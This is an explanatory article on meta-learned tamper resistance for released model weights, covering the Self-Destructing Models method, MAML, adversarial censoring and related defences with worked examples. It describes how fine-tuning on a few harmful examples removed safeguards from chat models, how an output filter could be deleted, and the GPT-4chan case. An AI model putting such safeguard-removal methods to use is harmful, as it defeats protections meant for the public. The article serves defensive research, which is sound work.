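# Meta-Learned Tamper Resistance: From MAML to Self-Destructing Models

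## Fine-tuning and the release of model weights

Meta-learned tamper resistance is an approach to AI safety in which a developer trains a neural network to be hard for others to retrain for harmful purposes. It is meant for models that developers publish in full. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, and a small amount of training can remove its safeguards or give it an ability the developer never intended. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives such changes. Meta-learning means training a model for how it will behave after further training.

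In *Self-Destructing Models*, Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues at Stanford University (2022) proposed an early method for training a language model so that adapting it to one chosen harmful task would take about as much effort as starting from random weights, while the model could still do its intended job. They tested the method on a very small model.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A text classifier, for example, takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for each possible label. Before training, the parameters have random values and the probabilities are useless. Training improves the outputs by adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how bad the outputs are.

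The usual loss for training a classifier is cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The average over the training examples is written L(θ), where θ stands for all the network's parameters.

Gradient descent lowers this number step by step. The gradient, written ∇L(θ), holds one entry for each parameter: the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Each step moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

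θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If a parameter is 0.50, its gradient is 2, and the learning rate is 0.01, the step changes the parameter to 0.48. In practice, the gradient comes from a small random batch of examples, because computing it over the whole dataset at every step would be slow.

Wellesley College course slides compare the procedure to finding the bottom of a river canyon by looking all round and taking the steepest way down. For some simple models, the landscape has only one lowest point, and the walker will reach it from anywhere. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, where the starting point can affect where the walk ends and how many steps it takes. The Stanford method works by carefully choosing the initialisation, which is the set of parameter values from which training starts.

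Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large body of ordinary text, without human labels, by predicting either words hidden from it or the next word. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on new data, usually a far smaller set. It uses the same gradient descent but starts from the pretrained parameters instead of random numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the benefit as transfer: pretraining produces rich representations of word meaning, which make the later task easier to learn.

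Pretraining takes far more computation than fine-tuning. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a model on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Starting from the pretrained model, a reader could reproduce any of the paper's fine-tuning results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU (a Google chip for machine learning), or in a few hours on a graphics card. Anyone who downloads a published pretrained model can therefore skip pretraining and only has to fine-tune it. This is a large part of why people value open models, and it helps harmful users just as much.

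A classifier built on a pretrained network has two parts. The feature extractor is the pretrained network, which turns a text x into a list of numbers, h = π_θ(x), that summarises it. The output head is a small layer on top that turns those numbers into label probabilities. In the simplest case the head is one table of weights W, and the classifier computes softmax(hW), where softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities. To give the model a new task, a user replaces the head with a randomly initialised one, then fine-tunes the model.

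The user can then freeze the extractor and train only the head, which can succeed only if h already contains the information the new task needs. Alternatively, the user can update everything, as Devlin and colleagues did, so that the extractor can learn to supply information that was missing from h. Jurafsky and Martin note that small changes to the pretrained part, often only to its last few layers, are usually enough for reasonable performance. A defence that seems to work against someone who trains only a new head may therefore fail against someone who also adjusts the layers beneath it.

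### BERT and BERT-tiny

Devlin and colleagues introduced BERT, which uses the transformer design behind almost all current language models. To pretrain it, they picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. The standard version has 110 million parameters and the large version has 340 million.

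BERT-tiny is the smallest of 24 small BERT models of different shapes that Turc, Chang and colleagues pretrained for *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (2019). It has two layers, a summary vector of 128 numbers and 4.4 million parameters, which makes it 77 times smaller than the large BERT. Most of those parameters, 3.8 million, do very little processing because they belong to a table that stores 128 numbers for each of the 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. A head for a task with two labels adds only 256 weights. Turc and colleagues found that pretraining still matters for models this small, so even BERT-tiny benefits from pretraining in a way that a defender might try to remove. The Stanford group chose it because it requires less computation.

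BERT models, which Jurafsky and Martin call encoders, are used to label text. They read a whole passage at once, in both directions, and return a representation of it, which suits tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. A generative model such as GPT or LLaMA uses only the preceding tokens to predict the next one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so it can write an essay or a computer program. Both kinds of model have parameters trained by gradient descent on a loss, and an attacker fine-tunes both in the same way. They differ in the harm they can do and in how easily that harm can be measured. A classifier repurposed for harm sorts people or documents into categories, and its accuracy on held-out examples measures how well it does this. A generative model repurposed for harm may produce instructions, propaganda or malware, for which there is no single accuracy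 figure.

### What an attacker can do with the weights

Mitchell and colleagues use the term foundation model for a large pretrained model that many people adapt to many purposes. Such models are dual-use, meaning that people can adapt them for good or bad ends. Their examples include an oppressive government that adapts a language model to identify dissidents, a rogue actor who turns an object recognition system into targeting software for an armed drone, and drug discovery models that could help someone design neurotoxins.

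An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. The attacker is whoever fine-tunes the released model for a harmful task that the developer wants to block. The attacker has all the model's parameters, the code to run it, some labelled data for the harmful task and a compute budget. The attacker can replace the head, retrain any layer, try dozens of learning rates and keep the best run. This happens on the attacker's own machines, where the developer cannot observe or stop it. The developer also has to choose a defence before the attack, and if a weakness is found after release, publishing a corrected version does not change the copies already in circulation.

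In *Self-Destructing Models*, the later and longer version of the paper, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reviewed strategies for releasing models safely. They named restricted access and export controls as the main tools in use, and argued that policymakers and researchers needed new technology for finer control over how people use open models.

Export controls limit the flow of chips and other resources needed to build a powerful model, which makes pretraining harder for a country or group that lacks them. Someone who already has the weights can skip pretraining, and the hardware for fine-tuning is much easier to get.

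Access agreements try to limit the weights to trusted recipients. Meta took this approach in early 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, which it offered to approved researchers and government organisations. Soon after applications opened, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package. Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could then download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished. Such an agreement fails permanently if a single recipient breaks it. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let customers query the model over the internet. This protects the weights better, but outside researchers can no longer inspect and modify the model. Mitchell and colleagues considered this a real loss, citing the view that research on AI safety itself needs open access.

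Licences leave the weights public and forbid certain uses. They may well restrain a company with a legal department and a reputation to protect, but they have little hold over an anonymous user and none over a government that wants to find dissidents. Henderson and colleagues use GPT-J, an openly released language model, to illustrate how little stands in the way of a determined user. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a video about GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J that Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Mellor (2022) reported in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that the training data came to 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Kilcher then deployed the bot among the site's users. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the deployment, but only after it had happened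 (The Gradient, 2022). The case shows that one person with a public model and scraped text could do this without anyone's permission, though not that a novice could have, since Kilcher is a machine learning expert.

Output filters check what a model produces and block whatever breaks the rules. Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes images from written descriptions, came with a filter for unsafe pictures. The filter was separate software that ran after the image model had finished, so a user who had downloaded both could delete it. Such a filter can work well on a company's server, where customers can't reach the code.

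Alignment training puts the safeguard into the model's parameters by fine-tuning it to refuse harmful requests, so there is no separate filter to delete. More fine-tuning can reverse this, however. In *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (Stanford HAI, 2023), Peter Henderson describes an experiment from autumn 2023 in which he and colleagues from Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat on harmful examples. Ten examples, at a cost of $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, overrode many of the safeguards, and the model would then answer nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular and harmless dataset, also weakened the safeguards somewhat.

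OpenAI never released the weights of gpt-3.5-turbo, so the result for that model blurs the contrast between open and closed models. Henderson concluded that a closed model with a public fine-tuning service carries a risk closer to that of an open one. The company running the service can still screen the training data or close an account. Neither is possible once an attacker has downloaded the weights, so any remaining protection has to lie in the parameters and hold up while the attacker changes them. Mitchell and colleagues set out to build this kind of protection. They presented it as a complement to access controls that would increase the computing power, data and skill needed for misuse.

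### Publication history

Eric Mitchell, Peter Henderson, Christopher Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Chelsea Finn wrote the paper at Stanford. Finn had been first author, with Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, of *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced MAML, a method for finding an initialisation from which a few steps of fine-tuning succeed. The 2022 paper used the same technique to find an initialisation that makes fine-tuning on harmful tasks harder.

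"Self-Destructing Models" first appeared in July 2022 as a poster at two workshops of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Baltimore, one on adversarial machine learning on 22 July and *The First Workshop on Pre-training* on 23 July. The group posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 27 November 2022 and added a revised version on 9 August 2023. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), held from 8 to 10 August 2023, published the paper in its proceedings and gave it an honourable mention for best student paper. Mitchell is listed first in the workshop version and Henderson in the AIES version. The two contributed equally, and a randomisation tool set the original order.

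The 2022 workshop version discusses access restrictions only briefly. The 2023 revision contains the full review of release strategies, which could draw on the LLaMA leak of that spring. Its abstract also adds that the experiment was "small-scale".

Developers have kept publishing weights, and the models have grown. Jurafsky and Martin's January 2026 draft uses Llama 3 as its example of a large language model. Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, about 92,000 times as many as BERT-tiny. Meta released its weights for download and cannot recall the copies.

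## How MAML trains a model to be easy to fine-tune

A model's starting weights largely determine how much a few steps of fine-tuning can achieve. Standard methods for setting random starting weights keep early training stable, but *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they do not give a model a promising starting point for a whole family of tasks. Pretraining often does, though only as a by-product. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) points out that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee an initialisation that is good for fine-tuning.

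MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) optimizes a model's starting weights for easy fine-tuning. Each training step simulates a short fine-tuning run on a copy of the model, then updates the starting weights based on how well the fine-tuned copy performs. "Model-agnostic" means the method works with any model trained by gradient descent.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* compares MAML with ordinary pretraining in a toy experiment. Each task was to reproduce a sine wave from a few of its points, and the waves differed in height and horizontal position. Finn and colleagues first trained a small network on all the waves together. It learned little more than their average, because the same input had different correct outputs in different waves. When they fine-tuned it on five points from a new wave, its mean squared error was 2.41 after one gradient step and 2.19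 after ten. A network trained with MAML had errors of 0.67 and 0.35. The MAML network could also predict the half of a wave from which it had no points, and it kept improving for up to ten steps, although its training had simulated only one.

Nichol and colleagues used a version of this test in which the waves average to zero at every input. Joint training then favours a network that always outputs zero. The MAML network also outputs roughly zero before fine-tuning, but its internal features let it fit a new wave quickly. Two networks can therefore make similar predictions on release but behave very differently after further training, and a defence built into the initialisation depends on this.

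### The algorithm

MAML needs a distribution of tasks, meaning a large family from which a program can draw tasks at random. In the image experiments, one task was to tell apart five randomly chosen classes of picture. The algorithm also needs two learning rates, α for the simulated fine-tuning and β for the changes to the initialisation. It starts with random weights θ and repeats these steps:

1. Sample a batch of tasks from the distribution.
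2. For each task i, draw a few labelled examples and compute the gradient of the task's loss at the current initialisation, ∇Lᵢ(θ).
3. Take a gradient step to get an adapted copy of the weights for that task: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). The original θ stays where it was.
4. Draw fresh examples from the same task and measure the adapted copy's loss on them, Lᵢ(θᵢ′).
5. Add up these losses over the batch and update the original weights: θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′), where the gradient is with respect to θ.

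Steps 2 and 3 form the inner loop, and step 5 is the outer loop. After each outer update the program throws the adapted copies away and starts again from the new θ. The inner loop above has a single gradient step, but it can have several. Their number, K, is the inner-loop depth. (The MAML paper itself uses K for the number of labelled examples, as in "K-shot learning".)

Written as one formula, the objective is to minimise

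Σ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

over θ. Ordinary joint training would minimise Σ Lᵢ(θ), the loss before any fine-tuning. MAML puts no direct value on that loss, so the initialisation may do badly on every task as long as one step repairs it.

The fresh examples in step 4 matter because a model can lower its loss on a few examples by memorising them. Nichol and colleagues compare using separate examples for the outer update to cross-validation, in which a model is judged on data held back from its training. They also found that a variant of MAML that needs less computation did significantly worse when the examples for the outer update overlapped with those from the inner loop, and no choice of outer step size made up the difference.

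### The outer gradient

Step 5 is the unusual one, because the loss depends on θ only through a gradient step that itself depends on θ. Take one task, and write L_A for the loss on the examples in the inner loop and L_B for the loss on the fresh ones. The adapted weights are

θ′ = θ − α∇L_A(θ)

and the outer loop needs the gradient of L_B(θ′) with respect to θ. A small change in θ moves θ′ in two ways. It shifts the point from which the step begins, which moves θ′ by the same amount. It also changes the slope at that point, and so the step itself. The chain rule combines the two:

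∇[L_B(θ′)] = (I − αH_A(θ)) ∇L_B(θ′)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and H_A is the Hessian of L_A, the matrix of its second derivatives. Each entry of the Hessian is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one parameter changes. The Hessian appears because the formula for θ′ contains the gradient of L_A, and differentiating that gradient gives second derivatives.

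The outer update only needs the product of the Hessian with one vector. Standard software can compute this with an extra backward pass through the network, without constructing the full Hessian, which would have about 19 trillion entries even for BERT-tiny.

With K inner steps, the weights pass through θ₀, θ₁ and so on up to θ_K, and each step contributes its own factor:

(I − αH(θ₀)) (I − αH(θ₁)) ⋯ (I − αH(θ_K₋₁)) ∇L_B(θ_K)

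MAML has to backpropagate through the entire simulated fine-tuning run, so Nichol and colleagues consider it a poor match for problems that need many fine-tuning steps. A defender would face the same problem, since an attacker may fine-tune for hundreds of steps.

The first-order approximation replaces every factor in brackets with the identity matrix I. This leaves only ∇L_B(θ_K), the ordinary gradient at the end of the simulated run. The program applies this gradient to the initialisation, treating the inner steps as constants. The method still differs from joint training, which takes its gradient at θ before any adaptation.

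Nichol and colleagues worked out how much the first-order approximation loses when the inner steps are small. On average, the full outer gradient has two main parts. One lowers the loss across all tasks, as joint training does. The other makes the gradients from different batches of the same task point in similar directions, so that a step on one batch also helps on the next. The first-order version keeps all of the first part and half of the second, so it still promotes fast learning, but less strongly.

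### A worked example with two tasks

A constructed example with a single parameter makes these formulas concrete. One task has a shallow loss with its minimum at −1, and the other has a steep loss with its minimum at +1:

L₁(θ) = ½(θ + 1)²  and  L₂(θ) = (3/2)(θ − 1)²

Their second derivatives, or curvatures, are 1 and 3. The inner loop takes one step with α = 0.3.

Joint training minimises L₁ + L₂. The slope of the sum is (θ + 1) + 3(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 0.5. The steep task has three times the weight of the shallow one, so the starting point lies closer to the steep task's minimum.

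Now consider what one gradient step does. On a quadratic loss with curvature c, the step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − αc. For the shallow task this factor is 0.7, so most of the distance remains. For the steep task it is 0.1, so a single step covers 90% of the distance wherever it begins. The losses after the step, as functions of the starting point, are

½ × 0.49 × (θ + 1)²  and  ½ × 0.03 × (θ − 1)²

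MAML minimises the sum of these. Setting its slope, 0.49(θ + 1) + 0.03(θ − 1), to zero gives θ ≈ −0.88. The steep task now has hardly any weight because one step nearly solves it from any value of θ, so the starting point moves almost all the way to the shallow task's minimum.

The first-order approximation drops one of the two factors of 1 − αc, which leaves weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a starting point of −0.4, between the other two.

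| Method | Starting point | Summed loss before the step | Summed loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.555 |
| First-order MAML | −0.40 | 3.12 | 0.118 |
| MAML | −0.88 | 5.33 | 0.057 |

Fine-tuning reverses the ranking of the three initialisations, so the one that performs best as released is the worst for adaptation. MAML's initialisation has more than three times the loss of the joint one before fine-tuning and about a tenth of the joint one's loss afterwards.

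The first-order result also stays at −0.4 however long the outer loop runs, because the missing factor changes the point where the slopes balance. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes this bias as irreducible. The bias is not always large, though, and *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives conditions under which the error does not affect convergence.

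In *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) proved a general version of this pattern for linear regression. They call a task hard if gradient descent converges on it slowly, so the shallow task above is the hard one. With plenty of data for the inner step, joint training weights each task by its curvature c, and MAML weights it by roughly c(1 − αc)². MAML therefore starts near the solutions of the hard tasks and relies on fine-tuning to reach those of the easy ones. It performs much better than joint training only if some tasks are much harder than others, and if the hard tasks have similar solutions that lie far from those of the easy tasks.

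A similar effect appeared in image classification, where the hard tasks had 20 classes and one labelled example of each. When nearly all the training tasks were hard, MAML reached 21.7% accuracy on new hard tasks, against 9.5% for joint training. When only 1% were hard, MAML reached 11.8% and joint training 8.2%. The tasks MAML samples during training therefore strongly affect which tasks it prepares a model for.

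### Results on images

The 2017 paper tested MAML on few-shot image classification, in which a model must learn new classes from one or five labelled examples of each. The images came from Omniglot, which has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and MiniImagenet, which has small colour photographs of everyday objects and animals. None of the test classes appeared in training.

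With five classes to choose from, MAML reached 98.7% accuracy on Omniglot from one example per class and 99.9% from five. With 20 classes it reached 95.8% and 98.9%. These were narrow improvements on methods that were already above 90%. MiniImagenet was harder and separated the methods more clearly:

| Method, five classes | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.86% | 49.79% |
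| Matching networks | 43.56% | 55.31% |
| Meta-learner LSTM | 43.44% | 60.60% |
| MAML, first-order | 48.07% | 63.15% |
| MAML | 48.70% | 63.11% |

Random guessing would score 20%. Matching networks classify a picture by comparing it with the labelled examples, and the meta-learner LSTM is a second network that learns how to update the classifier. MAML did better than both and added no parameters to the classifier. Finn and colleagues trained it for 60,000 outer updates on one graphics card, using five inner steps in training and ten at test time.

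The first-order version did about as well as full MAML, with differences well within the margins of error, and made the network computation about 33% faster. Finn and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that networks of the type they used are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are close to zero and ignoring them makes little difference.

First-order MAML does not always match full MAML. When Nichol and colleagues ran the original code on Omniglot with 20 classes and one example of each, the first-order version scored 89.4% and full MAML scored 95.8%. The size of the inner step may be part of the reason, because the term that the first-order version drops is proportional to the step size α, which was 0.1 for the 20-class Omniglot models and 0.01 for MiniImagenet. Some later defences for large models still rely on first-order gradients.

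MAML's accuracy figures are now out of date. *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (Miao, Talavera and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.71% and 90.35% on MiniImagenet with a 22-million-parameter network. Much of that accuracy comes from pretraining. A basic version of the model scored 30.49% from one example without pretraining and 73.85% with it.

### What the initialisation contains

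A MAML initialisation could work because the network can change rapidly, or because it already contains features that suit new tasks. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested this by training networks with MAML and then freezing some layers during fine-tuning on new tasks. When they froze every layer except the output head, accuracy on MiniImagenet fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The same layers also barely changed during normal fine-tuning, when they were not frozen. For these image tasks, the outer loop had mainly produced reusable features, and the inner loop had mainly fitted a new head to them.

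Later work on language models found smaller and less consistent benefits. Africa, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining*, pretrained four Llama-style models with 11 million to 570 million parameters. They alternated ordinary next-word prediction with first-order MAML on tasks that involved identifying which of 32 words was missing from a sentence. The models reached a given training loss 1.3 to 1.6 times faster than ordinary ones, but only the smallest became better at predicting general text. *Meta-Pretraining for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Named Entity Recognition in Low-Resource Philippine Languages* (2025) measured how long later fine-tuning took. MAML shortened it by about 8% for the largest and smallest models, did little for the others, and left the first few gradient steps essentially unchanged.

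A result from Africa and colleagues suggests that a defence built this way may not last. They tested whether models could find names of people, places and organisations in Tagalog and Cebuano after fine-tuning on other languages. When they fine-tuned only the head, MAML raised the 65-million-parameter model's score from 0.088 to 0.221 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the advantage shrank to 0.026, and the largest model did slightly worse with MAML than without it. They attribute this to full fine-tuning quickly overriding what meta-learning put into the weights. Their inner loop had adapted only a small head, so it never simulated full fine-tuning. Since an attacker can update all the weights, a defender's inner loop should probably do so too.

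### Sensitivity and the reversed aim

Finn and colleagues offer another way to think about MAML: it maximises the sensitivity of new tasks' losses to the parameters. High sensitivity means that a small change in the weights can produce a large improvement. For a small inner step, and using the same data for both losses, the loss after the step is approximately

L(θ) − α‖∇L(θ)‖²

where ‖∇L(θ)‖ is the length of the gradient. There are two ways to make this small. The initialisation can already have a low loss, or it can have a steep gradient that lets one step remove much of the loss. Both occur in the two-task example. At MAML's starting point the shallow task's loss is nearly zero, while the steep task's gradient has a size of 5.65, compared with 1.5 at the joint starting point. Sensitivity is therefore only part of what MAML produces, but it is the part that distinguishes it most clearly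 from joint training.

For a harmful task, a defender wants the opposite, a high loss that an attacker can reduce only a little by following the gradient. The loss has to stay high along the whole path that fine-tuning is likely to take, because an attacker can make up for a small gradient at the starting point by raising the learning rate. An inner loop simulates that path.

Henderson and colleagues cite MAML as evidence that an initialisation can encode how a network will behave after fine-tuning. Their method keeps MAML's two loops. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task, and the outer loop changes the initialisation so that the copy ends up worse at that task.

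MAML samples many tasks and is tested on new ones, so its initialisation has to suit a whole family of tasks. Henderson and colleagues gave up this broad distribution. They assume that the developer knows the harmful task in advance and has data for it, and they train against that task alone. This doesn't train the model to resist a related task, or even the same task with different data, and they left that problem to future work.

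The narrower aim removes one difficulty. *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning* (Baik, Hong and Lee, 2019) showed that the tasks in MAML's batches often pull the shared initialisation in different directions, especially in the deeper layers, so it ends up as a compromise that suits none of them well. Using a single harmful task in the inner loop avoids this conflict. But the harmful task conflicts with the desired one, because the same weights have to perform the desired task and still fail at the harmful one after fine-tuning.

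## Why removing information does not prevent relearning

A developer who wants to stop people using a model to identify gender could try to remove all information about gender from the numbers the model computes. Adversarial censoring attempts this by training the model against a classifier that is trained to recover gender from those numbers. Self-destructing models draw on this method as well as on MAML. Henderson and colleagues compared the two approaches, censoring and self-destructing models, and found that censoring had no apparent effect in their experiment once an attacker fine-tuned the model. Censoring targets what a classifier can recover from the model as released, which doesn't reliably indicate what the model can learn with a little more training.

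### Adversarial censoring

In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), Edwards and Storkey developed the method mainly for fairness. One of their tasks was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, without letting the prediction depend on gender. Deleting the gender column does not achieve this because other columns correlate with gender, so they trained an encoder to turn each record x into a representation h = π_θ(x) that was useful for the prediction but contained as little information about gender as possible.

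Three other networks read h. A predictor estimates the desired label, a decoder reconstructs the original record, and an adversary outputs a(h), its estimated probability that the sensitive attribute s is 1. The training objective is

min over θ, max over φ of: αC + βD + γE

Here φ stands for the adversary's parameters and θ for everyone else's. C is the decoder's error, E is the predictor's cross-entropy, and α, β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The censoring term is

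D = average of s·log a(h) + (1 − s)·log(1 − a(h))

D is minus the adversary's cross-entropy. If the two groups are the same size, an adversary that can only guess has D = −0.69, and a perfect one has D = 0. The adversary's updates push D up and the encoder's push it down. The encoder could reduce the adversary to guessing by giving every record the same h, but that would also ruin the prediction, so the other two terms are needed to prevent this.

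Edwards and Storkey alternated between updating the adversary and updating the other networks. They warned that the balance is delicate because an adversary that is too good gives the encoder weak gradients, while one that is too poor gives it uninformative gradients.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, had already found a way to train the feature extractor and the adversary in a single pass. They placed a gradient reversal layer between the two. The layer leaves values unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, where λ sets the strength of the censoring. If ordinary training on the adversary's loss would lower a weight in the extractor by 0.02, the reversed gradient with λ = 1 raises it by 0.02, which makes the adversary's task harder. The adversary's own weights come after the layer, so they still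 follow the normal gradient.

Ganin and Lempitsky wanted image classifiers trained on labelled synthetic pictures to work on unlabelled real ones, so their adversary predicted whether a picture was synthetic or real. Later researchers used the same approach for privacy, style transfer and fairness, according to *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018).

Edwards and Storkey saw a practical advantage for fairness in having one party produce the censored representations and letting another build any predictor on top of them. They proved that, among classifiers in a given class that take h as input, none can treat the two groups more differently than the best one can tell them apart. The result assumes that nobody changes the encoder.

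### When the adversary fails but the information remains

Even with the encoder fixed, an adversary's failure during training is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets with gradient reversal, then froze them and trained a new classifier on their representations. In one test, the network predicted a tweet's sentiment while the adversary tried to predict the author's race, which the dataset had inferred from language and location. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A new classifier with the same architecture and data reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets the network had not trained on. Without gradient reversal the figure was 64.5%, so the method removed some of the information but not all.

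Censoring failed more severely on a dataset of short online biographies, which Henderson and colleagues later used too. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to predict each person's profession and used gradient reversal to censor gender. The adversaries' accuracy fell close to chance during training, but new classifiers recovered gender with over 99% accuracy. Classifiers reached about 97% on a BERT model fine-tuned without censoring, so the censoring had not made gender harder to recover.

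Ravfogel and colleagues proposed R-LACE, a more reliable method for a narrower goal. It is a form of concept erasure, which removes the directions that reveal an attribute from a finished model's representations h. R-LACE looks for a projection matrix P that makes even the best linear classifier predict the attribute as poorly as possible from Ph. Removing a single direction from the fine-tuned BERT representations cut accuracy at predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, barely above the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 85.12% to 85.09%. But the protection covers only linear classifiers. In a separate test on word vectors, simple non-linear classifiers still recovered gender more than 90% of the time after R-LACE had reduced linear ones to chance. An attacker could also delete P from a released model as easily as an output filter,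 because P would be a separate matrix after the encoder.

Non-transferable learning has a different purpose, which is to protect a company's investment in a model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained image classifiers to work on one source of data and fail on another. Their loss is

L_S − min(β, α·L_A·L_dis)

where L_S is the loss on the permitted data, L_A is the loss on the blocked data, and L_dis measures how far apart the two kinds of data lie in the model's representation. The cap β stops the second term from taking over. A network trained normally on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds was 97.0% accurate on plain digits. With the new loss it scored 11.7%, about the same as guessing among ten digits, and its accuracy on the permitted images fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

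Wang and colleagues considered retraining. They included L_dis because, without it, the feature extractor might barely change, and a user could restore the blocked ability by tuning the classifier on a few labelled examples. They also tried six methods for removing an owner's watermark, some of which retrain the network, and accuracy on the marked images stayed below 17%. But removing a watermark is a different aim from teaching the model the blocked task with correct labels. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) notes that work in this area had mostly measured accuracy on the blocked data directly and neglected fine-tuning.

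### Unreadable now or hard to relearn

Censoring and erasure aim to make an attribute unreadable, meaning that the best output head of a given type does no better than chance when the extractor stays frozen. A defence for open weights has to make the attribute hard to relearn, so the loss on the harmful task must stay high after any fine-tuning the attacker has the resources to run. This requirement is stronger because training a head on a frozen extractor is one of the attacks it covers.

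Making information unreadable in a model's representations can be enough for fairness, because a lender who receives only the censored representations cannot change the encoder that produced them. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker also had no access to the encoder. But someone who downloads an open-weight model has the encoder and can train it.

A constructed model with two weights shows the gap. Its output is v × w × x, where w plays the part of the feature extractor and v the output head. There is one training example, with x = 1 and a target of 1, and the loss is the squared error:

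L = (vw − 1)²

The gradients are

∂L/∂w = 2v(vw − 1)  and  ∂L/∂v = 2w(vw − 1)

Censoring sets w = 0. The representation wx is then 0 for every input, so no choice of v can recover the attribute from it, and the loss is 1.

An attacker now fine-tunes both weights, starting from v = 0.5 and w = 0. The gradient for w is 2 × 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −1, so the first step, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves w to 0.1. The gradient for v is 0 on that step because w is 0. From the second step on, both weights grow, and each makes the other's gradient larger. After ten steps, the output is 0.80 and most of the loss is gone.

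The result depends heavily on v, even though w = 0 in every case:

| Starting value of v | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.038 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each weight's gradient is zero when the other weight is zero, so fine-tuning stalls when v and w are both 0. This is a saddle point rather than a minimum, because raising both weights together would lower the loss. The attacker can escape by resetting v to 0.5, which gives the first row of the table.

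The same problem arises in LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that leaves a model's weight matrices unchanged and adds to each one the product of two small trainable matrices. The product has to start at zero so that training begins from the original model. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains that setting both matrices to zero would start training at a saddle point, where no learning occurs, so users set one to zero and the other to random numbers.

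An attacker who attaches a new random head does much the same thing unintentionally. To be useful, a trap like v = w = 0 would have to lie deeper in the network, among weights that the attacker cannot reset without losing some of the benefit of pretraining. It would also have to leave the desired task intact. The toy model does not meet this requirement, because with w = 0 it cannot perform any task.

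Censoring does not favour any row of the table over another, because it depends only on the loss before fine-tuning. A single simulated step separates the rows. With w = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the loss after one step is (1 − 0.2v²)², which is highest at v = 0. An outer loop that raised this loss while holding w at 0 would therefore shrink v towards the saddle point. Henderson and colleagues similarly describe their algorithm as becoming adversarial censoring if it takes no inner-loop steps and leaves out an extra adjustment to the adversary's predictions.

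### Model editing as a precedent

Researchers had already trained networks for their behaviour after an update, with the aim of making mistakes easier to correct. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, wanted to fix a model's answer on one input with a few gradient steps, without spoiling its answers on others. Their method, Editable Training, minimises

L_base(θ) + c_edit·L_edit(θ) + c_loc·L_loc(θ)

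L_base is the ordinary loss before any edit. L_edit measures how far the model still is from giving the corrected answer after up to k gradient steps, and L_loc measures how much those steps changed its predictions on other inputs. The two constants set the balance among the three terms.

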